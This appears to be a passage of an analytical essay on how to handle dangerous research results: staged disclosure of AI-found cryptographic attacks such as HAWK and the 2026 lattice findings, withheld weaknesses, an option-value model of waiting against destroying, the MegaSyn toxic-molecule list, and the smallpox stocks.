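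The work was also already partly known. Fouchier had described it at a conference in September 2011, and editors, reviewers and colleagues had read the papers, so other virologists knew it could be done. Because flu had no equivalent of a software patch, the board could not name a date when the methods would become harmless. It would have had to keep them from the public indefinitely while giving them to a growing number of laboratories.

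The board's first request was reasonable but came too late. A holder that wants to publish an outline and withhold the methods needs to settle beforehand who may see the methods, who decides, and what would end the restriction. The two teams and their journals had to improvise all three after the papers were written.

### HAWK and the lattice papers

Anthropic has twice taken attacks on cryptography through all six steps. The one that researchers could run from start to finish targeted HAWK, a method for signing digital messages so that recipients can tell who sent them. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. It was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview and one researcher took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find the attack, which halved HAWK's effective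 key strength.

The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version, which its designers had published as a practice target, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack but were weaker than their designers had promised, and restoring their strength would have required much longer keys.

Anthropic sent the attack on HAWK to its designers in June and published it on July 28. Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), part of a company that sells security assessments, followed the discussion on the public mailing list for candidate standards. A cryptographer independently confirmed the attack within about five hours. About 17 hours after publication, the designers withdrew HAWK because either repair would have made it uncompetitive. Their website, *Hawk*, records the withdrawal.

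The designers could announce a considered decision within seventeen hours because they had already had at least four weeks to study the attack. That is the best argument for telling them first. The wait also carried some risk. Another researcher had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find a different, weaker attack on HAWK, and had a draft dated July 17. If that researcher had published it immediately, the designers would have had to respond before they were ready.

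The second case involved ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards already in use. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 16 Anthropic gave several cryptographers and the US government drafts of four papers about lattice problems. One described a new attack that would need a quantum computer. The other three supported the security of an alternative design.

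The outside readers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. Its report, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), came out with the papers on November 30. The panel found that the attack would require far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks would need far fewer operations but are still infeasible.

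The attack matters because, if designers enlarged the standards in a certain way, the effort of breaking them would rise much more slowly than experts had believed. The panel expected others to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would ever threaten a real system. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, to choose the highest security level they could support, and to make it easy to replace one method with another. Ryan (2026), writing for Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography.

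| | HAWK | Lattice papers |
|---|---|---|
| Whom Anthropic told first | The designers, with advance copies for the US government and industry | Several cryptographers and the US government |
| Time before publication | Between four and eight weeks | Two weeks |
| Was the target in use? | No | Yes |
| Who assessed the attack in public | Cryptographers on a mailing list | A panel whose report came out the same day |
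| What happened to the target | Its designers withdrew it | It remained a standard |

The two cases called for different first readers. HAWK's design team could decide its future alone. No single team could repair the lattice standards, and the main danger was that people would misread the papers and either abandon a sound method or delay replacing an older one that a quantum computer could break far more easily. A panel could reduce that danger by giving the public a clear judgement on the first day.

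Staged disclosure could not prevent rumours. On the weekend before publication, people speculated online that an AI company had broken widely used encryption. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, traced some of this to a report in *The Guardian* about important findings that AI companies had not published. The rumours may have concerned separate weaknesses in current cryptography, which Anthropic and OpenAI announced the following week without releasing the details. People who knew only that somebody had found something could not tell a theoretical attack from a practical one. Anthropic might have prevented some of the alarm by announcing on November 16 that a panel was reviewing results with no immediate practical effect, although this would also have helped rivals work out where to look.

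A panel also sees only what the holder shows it. If a company submits one successful attack but not its failures, the panel can't tell whether the model tried one system or a hundred. The Cryptography Incident Review Group therefore asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Companies could easily provide this, and the failed attacks would then be evidence that a system is strong.

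Anthropic could publish the full details in both cases because attackers could do little with them. Nobody relied on HAWK, and nobody has a quantum computer remotely capable of the lattice attack. In its July report on HAWK, the company wrote that researchers should consider how to react if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use. It thought the answer would need input from universities, governments and industry.

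## Why did OpenAI and Anthropic withhold cryptographic weaknesses in 2026?

When Anthropic asked in July how researchers should react to a weakness in systems that people already use, it may have had a real case in mind. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each found such weaknesses, told the US government and kept the methods of attack secret. Their main reason was that organisations need time to replace the affected cryptography, and publishing the methods would let attackers exploit the weaknesses before then. This justifies withholding the methods, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the names of the affected algorithms, which the companies also did.

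### From private talks to a joint statement

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report (VandeHei, 2026), describes private talks that began in the summer, months before the public heard anything. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They spoke to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and helps protect America's own secrets.

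On December 2, 2026, the NSA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI companies* that the agency did not identify the companies or the algorithms. The NSA urged owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It also urged them to list their vulnerable algorithms and make it easy to swap one algorithm for another.

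The NSA issued a second, calmer statement that day with the National Cyber Director's office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) reports that the three agencies cited AI models' success with unsolved mathematical problems. Officials were bringing AI developers and chipmakers together with energy and healthcare companies to prepare for a time when criminals have the same abilities. A few hours later, eight large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the government's advice. OpenAI and Anthropic did not confirm that the discoveries were theirs until three days later.

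The *Financial Times* had already linked the two companies to the warning on Thursday, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, told the newspaper that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement on Saturday, December 5.

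### What they disclosed and what they kept back

In that statement the companies disclosed that:

- weaknesses exist in some of the cryptography that protects the internet;
- the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there;
- researchers at the two companies found them separately, "in recent months", while testing unreleased models;
- the findings are not an immediate threat to the public;
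- the new post-quantum standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rely on different mathematics and are unaffected;
- both companies will finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner.

OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They also gave no estimate of the computing power an attack would need and did not say whether they had both found the same weaknesses.

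The maker of a program can patch a programming mistake, but these weaknesses are in the mathematics. If a mathematical problem turns out to be easier to solve than people believed, every program that relies on its difficulty is weaker, and the owners have to replace the method. Because the weaknesses have always existed, someone else could also have found them years ago and kept quiet.

### Do defenders need the time?

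Withholding a method of attack gives defenders time to replace their cryptography, but their planned timelines vary widely. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years but now aim for mid-2027. Sabin notes that in March Google had recommended a 2029 deadline. A June executive order gives the most important federal systems until the end of 2030 to replace the methods that set up secret keys, and until the end of 2031 to replace digital signatures, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026).

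A federal agency that took all the time allowed to replace its keys would therefore rely on the old methods for three and a half years longer than the companies that know what is wrong with those methods. The companies may simply be moving faster because they have plenty of money and fewer old machines. But outsiders can't tell whether they are hurrying because of what they know about the danger.

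It would be risky to count on the secret lasting until 2030. At a constant rediscovery rate of 0.2 a year, one of the rates used earlier, someone else has about an 11 per cent chance of finding a given weakness by mid-2027 and a 56 per cent chance by the end of 2030.

New encryption also can't protect data that was copied under the old encryption. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Suppose a clinic's records must stay private for 20 years, and it replaces its encryption at the end of 2030. The last records it sends with the old method must stay secret until the end of 2050, but any copies an eavesdropper has made will still have the old encryption. Switching in mid-2027 instead would protect three and a half more years of records.

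Digital signatures are different because a forged one is useful mainly while recipients still accept the old method, so most of the danger ends when they stop. This difference is probably one reason the executive order sets an earlier date for keys than for signatures. It also makes it hard to say when the companies could safely publish, because a method for reading old messages could expose everything spies had stored even after everyone has switched to new methods.

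The companies have announced no date or condition for publishing their methods. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, wrote on December 3 that researchers had given the industry time to act before any techniques became public. This suggests that he expects publication at some point, but slow organisations have little reason to hurry without a deadline.

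### Will others find the same weaknesses?

Anthropic and OpenAI warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". Their own discoveries support the warning, because the two companies found weaknesses separately, although not the same ones.

CyberScoop reports that the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) similarly expect the public to have broad access to the hacking skills of today's leading models within the year, despite the companies' efforts to restrict them. This is weaker evidence for cryptography, because a model that is good at finding flaws in programs may be poor at finding new mathematical attacks.

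The likelihood of rediscovery is a strong reason to warn people quickly, but less clearly a reason to withhold the methods. If a rival government is about to find the same attack, publishing it gives that government little, while keeping it secret leaves defenders knowing less than their opponent. But many criminals who would never have found the attack themselves could use it once it was published, so the companies have good reason to keep it from them for as long as they can.

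### Is the replacement ready?

The strongest argument for withholding the methods is that people don't need them to protect themselves. NIST has been publishing post-quantum standards since 2024, and an organisation can adopt these without knowing what is wrong with its old cryptography. The officials who dealt with the bird flu papers in 2012 had no comparable protection to offer, and neither would someone who held a recipe for a new virus.

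But installing the replacement takes work. Some equipment keeps the same built-in protection for its whole working life, and Sabin reports that the NSA warned of lasting weaknesses and costly replacements if owners buy the wrong equipment. Products also have to pass tests before the government will rely on them. A NIST official told Johnson that the agency had a backlog of post-quantum products to validate, and that clearing it was the fastest way to help. In a separate article, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, Johnson (2026) took the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse was imminent, but noted that the companies still wanted everyone to move faster.

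Outsiders also have to take the companies' and the government's word that the new standards are safe from these weaknesses. The standards use different mathematics, which is reassuring, but cryptographers who can't see the methods can't test whether someone could extend them to the new standards. An outside panel assessed Anthropic's separate lattice papers, but there was no comparable public assessment of the weaknesses in current cryptography. Whitehouse's remark that the discovery was valid is useful because it came from outside the two companies, but it was one sentence from an official whose agency had learned of the discovery from the NSA.

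### Setting priorities without the names

Few organisations can replace all their cryptography at once. Suppose a bank has 1,000 systems, of which 250 use an affected algorithm, and it can replace 200 systems a year. If it knows which algorithm is weak, it can fix 200 of the 250 in the first year. If it doesn't know and chooses systems at random, it will fix about 50 of the affected systems and leave about 200 exposed.

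Knowing the affected algorithm's name matters much less if nearly every system uses it. If 900 of the 1,000 systems do, the bank will fix about 180 of them in the first year without the name and 200 with it. The companies said only that the weaknesses affect "some" of the cryptography that protects the internet, so the bank can't tell how many of its systems are affected.

Federal agencies can still set some priorities without learning what the AI companies found. In June, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memorandum directing agencies to move their critical systems to post-quantum cryptography first. Agencies can also decide which of their data must stay secret longest. But if two systems are equally important and only one has a weakness the companies found,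 an agency can't know which to replace first.

Publishing the names would also help attackers, because they would know where to look, and knowing that saved most of the work in Heelan's tests on Linux. But the companies had already narrowed the search by saying that the fault lies in the mathematics and that the new standards do not share it. A well-funded intelligence agency could draw up a short list from that, and would have been studying everything on it anyway. The names would probably help a small company with no cryptographer more than such an agency. They could also significantly help less capable attackers who can buy access to a strong model, unless the safeguards that the companies have promised to strengthen stop the model from helping.

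Some defenders already know more than others. Prince wrote of Cloudflare, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) warned that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was becoming the private property of two AI companies and the officials they consult. The group is somewhat wider than that. It includes at least Cloudflare and the British government, though neither has said how much it learned. Briefing Cloudflare early makes sense because it protects many other organisations, but a regional hospital that runs its own equipment has to act on the public statements alone.

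### Two official messages in one day

In its own notice on December 2, the NSA wrote that the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, were "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". But in their joint statement, the NSA and the two other agencies found no "immediate and widespread threat". According to The Rupture Brief, Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

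Both can be true, because a threat may be serious without being immediate. The NSA was writing mainly for people who guard military and intelligence secrets, some of which must stay secret for decades. An attack that becomes practical in ten years is already a problem for them, but much less of a worry for someone shopping online next week. Neither announcement estimated when or how an attack might become practical, so readers had to work out this explanation for themselves.

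The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, was stronger than anything the agencies had written. Tangermann acknowledged in the article that no AI company had publicly announced breaking today's standard encryption.

The separate lattice papers, which described a theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards, added to the confusion because Anthropic published them two days before the NSA urged people to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography. Someone who read only the headlines could have concluded that the government was recommending cryptography that AI had just broken. In *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough*, Shao (2026) expected the NSA's announcement to add to the "confusion and mixed messages", and asked five members of the panel that had assessed the papers to explain. They could explain the published lattice attack,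 but this did not answer the questions about the secret findings.

The joint statement of December 5 cleared up part of this by establishing that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards. If the agencies had included both facts on December 2, they would have spared people three days of guessing, with no obvious harm to security. The British centre had told the *Financial Times* by Thursday that the discovery concerned other algorithms, so at least one of those facts was apparently not secret.

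### Buterin's complaint

People who hold cryptocurrency had particular reason to worry, because their money depends directly on cryptography and no bank will refund them if a thief forges a signature. The companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect Bitcoin. The Rupture Brief reports that Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 on the day of the joint statement and had fallen back by mid-afternoon.

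On Sunday, December 6, Vitalik Buterin warned that part of the cryptography behind Ethereum, the cryptocurrency network he co-founded, was "no longer comfortably safe". He was relying on rumours, not a published attack, according to *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network's Cryptography Is 'No Longer Comfortably Safe'* (Torpey, 2026). The rumours came through informal networks of people with knowledge of the findings, who he said had been early and right before. Buterin complained that nobody "with direct knowledge is yet willing to come out and say useful things directly".

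This is a reasonable complaint, and the researchers could address much of it without publishing a working attack. Someone in charge of a network would find it useful to know which algorithms to stop using and roughly how soon. Without that information, Buterin had to decide whether to repeat a rumour that might or might not be true.

Other people could confirm little of Buterin's account. The cryptographer Ian Miers replied that it matched what he was hearing, but added that his own information was third-hand. If both men had heard versions of the same story, Miers's reply was not independent evidence for Buterin's account.

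Earlier that day, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, had warned about a different piece of cryptography used by some privacy services. These include Tornado Cash, which mixes users' money to make their payments hard to trace. The foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds but said the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Within hours, however, Ethereum's most famous founder said that part of the network's cryptography was not comfortably safe.

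Within about three hours of the warning, users moved more than 5,000 ether, worth about $7.4 million, out of Tornado Cash's two largest pools. Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, accepted that warning users was legitimate but objected that "the warning names no attack, no cost, no security level". Justin Drake, a researcher at the foundation, linked the warning to the AI companies' findings, though no public evidence clearly supports that link. Neha Narula of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology guessed instead that the foundation had received no private disclosure and that somebody had noticed results on a public website.

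The people who moved their money probably made a sensible decision. If the danger was real, they may have protected their savings, and if it was not, they lost a small fee and some time. But vague warnings can do harm. After several that come to nothing, people may ignore one that matters, and a thief can easily imitate a warning that gives no details and tells people to move their money immediately.

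The vague warnings also had some good effects. On December 3, nine Bitcoin developers agreed to draft proposals for post-quantum signatures by the end of January 2027. The Ethereum Foundation put the same kind of change ahead of its other work. Buterin said developers had by then spent five weeks revising Ethereum's plans in that direction, so they started about a month before the NSA's warning. If hints about the findings prompted them, well-connected developers had a month's head start on everyone who waited for an official announcement.

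### Careful disclosure or slower research

The companies also defended looking for such weaknesses at all. They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution in disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser supports caution in disclosure because, if a finding could threaten systems in use, experts may need time to assess it and organisations may need time to protect themselves.

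Goldwasser opposes the second for two reasons. Cryptography became strong because researchers spent decades openly attacking one another's work. And nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI companies, so slowing legitimate research would not stop an adversary from finding the same thing. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest as well as great expertise.

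The distinction is useful, but it works best when the companies withhold findings only briefly. Until other cryptographers see a method, they can't build on it, try to improve it or discover that it is less dangerous than its finders feared. The longer the companies keep it secret, the more their caution also slows research. Goldwasser's praise for open inquiry and independent review fits the published lattice papers much better than findings that hardly anyone is allowed to read.

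Government officials may have wanted to slow the research itself. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the AI companies to pause their work on this kind of mathematics, and that it is unclear whether they all did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. VandeHei does not name the sources for this, and the companies' statement does not mention a request to pause.

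| | Anthropic and OpenAI, December 5 | VandeHei, December 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies involved | Anthropic and OpenAI | Those two and, to a lesser extent, Google |
| What they had achieved | Found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet | Made fast progress; had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing |
| Request to pause | No mention | Officials made one |
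| Danger from abroad | Other laboratories may make similar discoveries | China could steal the American work |
| Timing of the public warning | Both companies consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when | The NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies expected |

Most of these differences can be reconciled. A method can have a real weakness and still take too much computation to break, as the larger versions of HAWK did. Google may have made progress without finding anything it wanted to announce. The accounts of the timing are harder to reconcile, but the companies could have discussed a date with officials, and the NSA could then have acted before they did. That might also explain why the public learned the basic facts in stages between Wednesday and Saturday.

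The companies' silence about a pause is more important. They argued that testing their models for these abilities is good practice and that slower research would not stop adversaries. If officials had already asked them to stop some of that research, this argument was partly a reply to the government, and readers needed to know that to understand it. If VandeHei's sources were wrong, either company could correct them in a sentence.

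The case for a pause is stronger than Goldwasser suggests. She argues that adversaries can make the same discoveries themselves, but the officials were worried about theft. If a company turns a weakness into a complete attack, someone who steals the file can use it without any skill in mathematics. Stopping before that stage would leave less to steal. But the companies would also learn less about how soon an attack could become practical, which organisations most need to know when deciding whether to replace their cryptography in 2027 or wait until 2030.

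## When is it better to wait, to publish or to destroy?

OpenAI and Anthropic kept their cryptographic methods secret, which left them the option to publish later. Economists explained in the 1970s why such an option has value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an owner deciding whether to develop a wilderness. Building on it destroys it permanently, but an owner who waits can still build later, after learning more about what the wilderness is worth. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, made much the same argument. An owner who compares only today's estimates of costs and benefits may build too soon, because that comparison leaves out what the owner would have learned by waiting.

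This is the option value of delay. The OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, calls it "quasi-option value" and says it requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn more.

Someone holding an AI result has two choices that can't be undone, publishing it and destroying it, while the landowner has only one. Waiting keeps both open, but it isn't always right, even when there is something to learn. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument for waiting holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. For instance, a patient who will die this year gains nothing from a treatment published next year.

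### One result and three choices

Suppose a model produces a result that is probably useful but might be dangerous. Publishing it would benefit the public by 100 units if it is harmless and harm the public by 3,000 if it is dangerous. The units could be lives or millions of dollars. The holder thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the result is harmless.

Publishing now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 3,000 = −55 on average, and destroying the result is worth 0. If these were the only choices, the holder should destroy the result, even though it is almost certainly useful.

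Now suppose that a test in a year will show for certain whether the result is dangerous, and that waiting until then reduces the benefit by a tenth. If the result is harmless, the holder publishes it then and the public gains 90. If it is dangerous, the holder destroys it and nobody gains or loses anything. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5.

All of this value comes from the test. A holder who waited a year, learned nothing and published anyway would get 85.5 − 150 = −64.5, which is worse than publishing at once.

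### How likely a leak has to be

The result may leak before the test is ready. Call the chance of this *q*, and suppose that a leak has the same value as publishing now, −55. Waiting is then worth

85.5(1 − *q*) − 55*q* = 85.5 − 140.5*q*.

Destroying the result is better only if this is less than 0, which happens when *q* is above 85.5/140.5, or about 61 per cent. The holder should keep the result even if it is slightly more likely to leak than not.

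That conclusion depends heavily on how bad the worst case is. If the harm from a dangerous result is 30,000 instead of 3,000, publishing now has a value of −1,405, and destroying the result is better than waiting once the chance of a leak exceeds about 6 per cent.

| Loss if the result is dangerous | Value of publishing now | Value of waiting, with no leak | Destroying beats waiting if the chance of a leak is above |
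|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80 | 85.5 | Never |
| 3,000 | −55 | 85.5 | 61 per cent |
| 30,000 | −1,405 | 85.5 | 6 per cent |

At the illustrative theft rate of 0.1 a year used earlier, a secret has about a 10 per cent chance of getting out within a year. At that rate, the holder should wait if the loss from a disaster is 3,000 and destroy the result if the loss is 30,000. Two sensible people who disagree only about the size of the disaster could therefore give opposite advice.

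A holder who can't tell which loss is right should base the threshold on the average loss. If losses of 3,000 and 30,000 are equally likely, the average is 16,500 and the threshold is about 10 per cent. This is well below the halfway point between 6 and 61 per cent because the larger loss contributes much more to the average.

*q* should include only leaks that destruction would prevent, such as theft of the file. A rival may also rediscover the result, but that can happen whether or not the holder keeps a copy, so it makes both waiting and destroying look worse without changing the threshold between them. The argument that "it will get out anyway" is therefore a reason to destroy a result only if it refers to theft or a similar leak, because destroying the result won't stop someone else from finding it.

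### When the test is unreliable or never comes

Real tests for danger are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one is right 90 per cent of the time, for harmless and dangerous results alike, and the holder publishes the result if it passes. The chance of publishing a harmless result is then worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 90, or about 77. But a dangerous result has a one in ten chance of passing, so the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.1 × 3,000 = 15. Waiting is therefore worth about 62, compared with 85.5 if the test were perfect, and is still far better than destroying the result.

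With the larger loss, the same test is useless.

| How often the test is right | Value of waiting if the loss is 3,000 | Value of waiting if the loss is 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| 99 per cent | 83 | 70 |
| 90 per cent | 62 | −73 |
| 70 per cent | 15 | −390 |

Where the value is negative, the holder would do better to ignore the test and destroy the result. To be worth waiting for, the test has to be right about 64 per cent of the time if the loss is 3,000 and about 95 per cent if it is 30,000, so holders need more accurate tests for more dangerous subjects.

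The test may also never arrive. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed information about the land would arrive with time, whatever the owner did. He called this "independent learning". A company with a locked file of AI results can't count on it, since nobody outside the company knows what to study.

Suppose the test has only an even chance of being ready in a year, and the holder destroys the result if it isn't. With the loss back at 3,000, waiting is worth about 43, and a 44 per cent chance of a leak is enough to make destroying the result better. If the test has a one in ten chance of being ready, that threshold falls to 13 per cent. If the test will never be ready, any risk of a leak makes waiting worse than destroying.

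A holder could keep deciding to wait one more year. Suppose that each year the test has a 10 per cent chance of being ready, the secret has a 10 per cent chance of leaking, and the delay reduces the benefit to the public by another 10. In the first year, the holder gains 7.7 on average from the chance of a test and loses 5.5 from the chance of a leak. In the second year, the gain falls to 6.8 and the loss rises to 6.5, because a later release or leak brings the public less benefit. In the third year, the loss of 7.4 exceeds the gain of 6.0, so the holder should destroy the result after two years. A holder who sets such a limit at the beginning will find it easier to keep.

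Sometimes the only way to learn what a result can do is to let people use it. In that case, the holder can show it to a few outside specialists, or release a less powerful version, and watch what happens. This gives up some secrecy in return for information, so it makes sense only if the holder could still change plans after seeing something alarming.

### The case for destroying a result

A stored secret is at risk for as long as it exists. If thieves have a 2 per cent chance of stealing it each year, they have a 33 per cent chance of getting it within 20 years. The holder also has to pay for guards and secure computers for as long as it keeps the secret, even if it never uses it.

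The people in charge may change too. A careful company can run out of money and sell its files, or a government can order it to hand them over. Option value depends on whoever decides later deciding at least as well as the holder would today. If that is doubtful, keeping the choice open may do harm.

In the example, suppose that if the test shows the result is dangerous, there is a 20 per cent chance that whoever is then in charge keeps it and eventually uses or sells it. This lowers the value of waiting by 0.05 × 0.2 × 3,000 = 30, to 55.5. If the loss were 30,000 instead of 3,000, the value would fall by 300, and the holder should destroy the result today. This can be true even if every other condition for waiting is met, including a perfectly reliable check and a vault that no thief could enter.

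That is the best argument for destruction, I think it is fair to say, because better locks don't answer it.

### What destruction gives up

Destroying a result doesn't stop others from finding it, and it keeps defenders from using it. Suppose that if the result in the example is dangerous, an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of later finding it independently, and that a private warning to defenders would prevent the damage. Destroying the result and telling nobody is then worth −45 instead of 0, and is better than waiting only if the chance of a leak is above 93 per cent.

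A holder could warn the defenders first and then destroy the method. This works well if the defenders can protect themselves without seeing the method, but badly if they need it to check their repair.

Cheap AI weakens the arguments both for and against deleting a result. A company that deletes a result as cheap as those in OpenAI's October release loses little, but it also does little to stop an attacker, because anyone with a similar model can get the result for the same price. Deleting a result that took five years of laboratory work would throw away much more, but it would also hinder an attacker much more.

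Deletion is most attractive when a result is easy for its holder to regenerate and hard for everyone else. Suppose that, in the example, only the holder has a model that can find the result, and finding it again uses resources worth 1. The holder could delete the result now and regenerate it when the test is ready. This is worth 84.5, so it is better than storing the file if the chance of a leak is above 0.7 per cent. The holder must still guard the model, which would now be a more attractive target for a thief than the file, and the advantage ends when a rival's model can find the result too.

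### The list of 40,000 toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, faced this choice before the current generation of AI systems existed. It used software called MegaSyn to design possible drugs for rare diseases. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited the company to talk about how people might misuse such software. To find out, the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a scientist named Fabio Urbina had MegaSyn look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them.

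The software proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The company made none of them and stopped before narrowing down the list. It described the experiment at the conference and, in March 2022, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, but didn't publish the molecules.

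Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) reported what happened to the list. Ekins said that deleting it and keeping quiet had "definitely crossed our mind". He and Urbina decided against silence because other people could make such a list, or might already have made one. Urbina encrypted the file and kept it on a computer with no internet connection. Officials from the White House science office and the National Security Council then asked for a briefing and, at the end of it, for the data. Ekins refused, and they accepted his answer. As of September 2022, the list was still on Urbina's computer.

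Ekins wrote in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that strangers had emailed to ask for the molecules and that the company would never share them.

Experts disagreed about how dangerous the list was. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, found the article too alarmist. She told Radiolab that identifying a molecule is a long way from producing a weapon, and that scientists who tried to make known agents more harmful had often failed. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that software that could propose so many candidates so easily could still speed up the work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, takes a sensible position between them. The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect drug-design software towards harm, but it didn't show that the new molecules were toxic, because nobody had made or tested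 one.

The company would have lost almost nothing by deleting the list. It had no commercial use for the molecules and could have produced a similar list in one night. Radiolab describes the file as something to use in an emergency, if somebody recreated the list and began making the molecules, but the company could probably have run the software again then. Deletion would also have protected the public only slightly, because anyone with the right skills could have repeated the experiment, and the article had shown that it worked.

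Deletion looks slightly better than storage. Ekins refused the White House, but the next chief executive might not, and a nearly useless file isn't worth even a small risk of that. The decision to publish the article mattered more, and Ekins later seemed less sure about it. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the slides for a later talk, Ekins noted that publishing had led more people to take misuse seriously, then asked, "should it have even happened?" Even a cautious holder may not control when its work becomes public. According to the slides, the journal accidentally released the article before telling its authors, who had spent months with the reviewers deciding what to leave out.

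### The last smallpox stocks

For about 40 years, the World Health Organization (WHO) has been deciding whether to destroy the last known stocks of smallpox. The disease killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century alone before a vaccination campaign eradicated it (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). Two government laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep the live virus in freezers.

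The WHO originally planned to destroy both stocks in 1993. The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* reports that the WHO postponed this under pressure from the United States and other developed countries, which wanted to continue research in case the disease returned. The stocks survived even though, as Kreeger reports in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*, a committee of ten WHO experts agreed unanimously in 1994 that the danger of an accident or an attack outweighed the benefits of that research.

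A 2010 review for the WHO found that the remaining stocks of smallpox virus served no essential public health purpose. The following year governments held what Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, called a "stormy discussion", in which Russia and the United States wanted to keep the virus and other countries wanted to destroy it. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that in 2011 the World Health Assembly, in which the member states vote, reaffirmed its earlier decisions, which called for destroying the virus only once essential research was complete.

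Grant reported in *Researchers* that three scientists later asked for more time because there was still research to do. Their leader, Inger Damon, worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which holds the American stock. Their argument may still be right, but the people who most want to continue a line of research are poorly placed to judge when it is complete.

By 2024 the official advice had reversed. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* states that the committee agreed by consensus to keep the virus, that the Assembly endorsed this, and that the next review is due by 2029. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list visits to the Russian laboratory in November 2025 and the American one in spring 2026.

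Smallpox research proved useful in the meantime. PHM's *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing by a health campaign group, notes that many countries used smallpox countermeasures against mpox, a related disease. Nobody setting the 1993 deadline could have counted on this benefit, which is the kind that option value is meant to capture. It is less clear how much of the benefit depended on keeping the live virus. Those who favour destruction argue that scientists can make vaccines without it and already have its full genetic sequence.

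The history also shows how a wait can go on indefinitely. No single experiment would have settled whether to destroy the virus, so at each deadline somebody could truthfully say that there was more to learn. Meanwhile, the risk accumulated. If the chance of an escape were only one in 1,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one escape would reach about 3.5 per cent over the 36 years between the first deadline and the 2029 review. Governments could have asked for a real estimate each time they postponed the decision.

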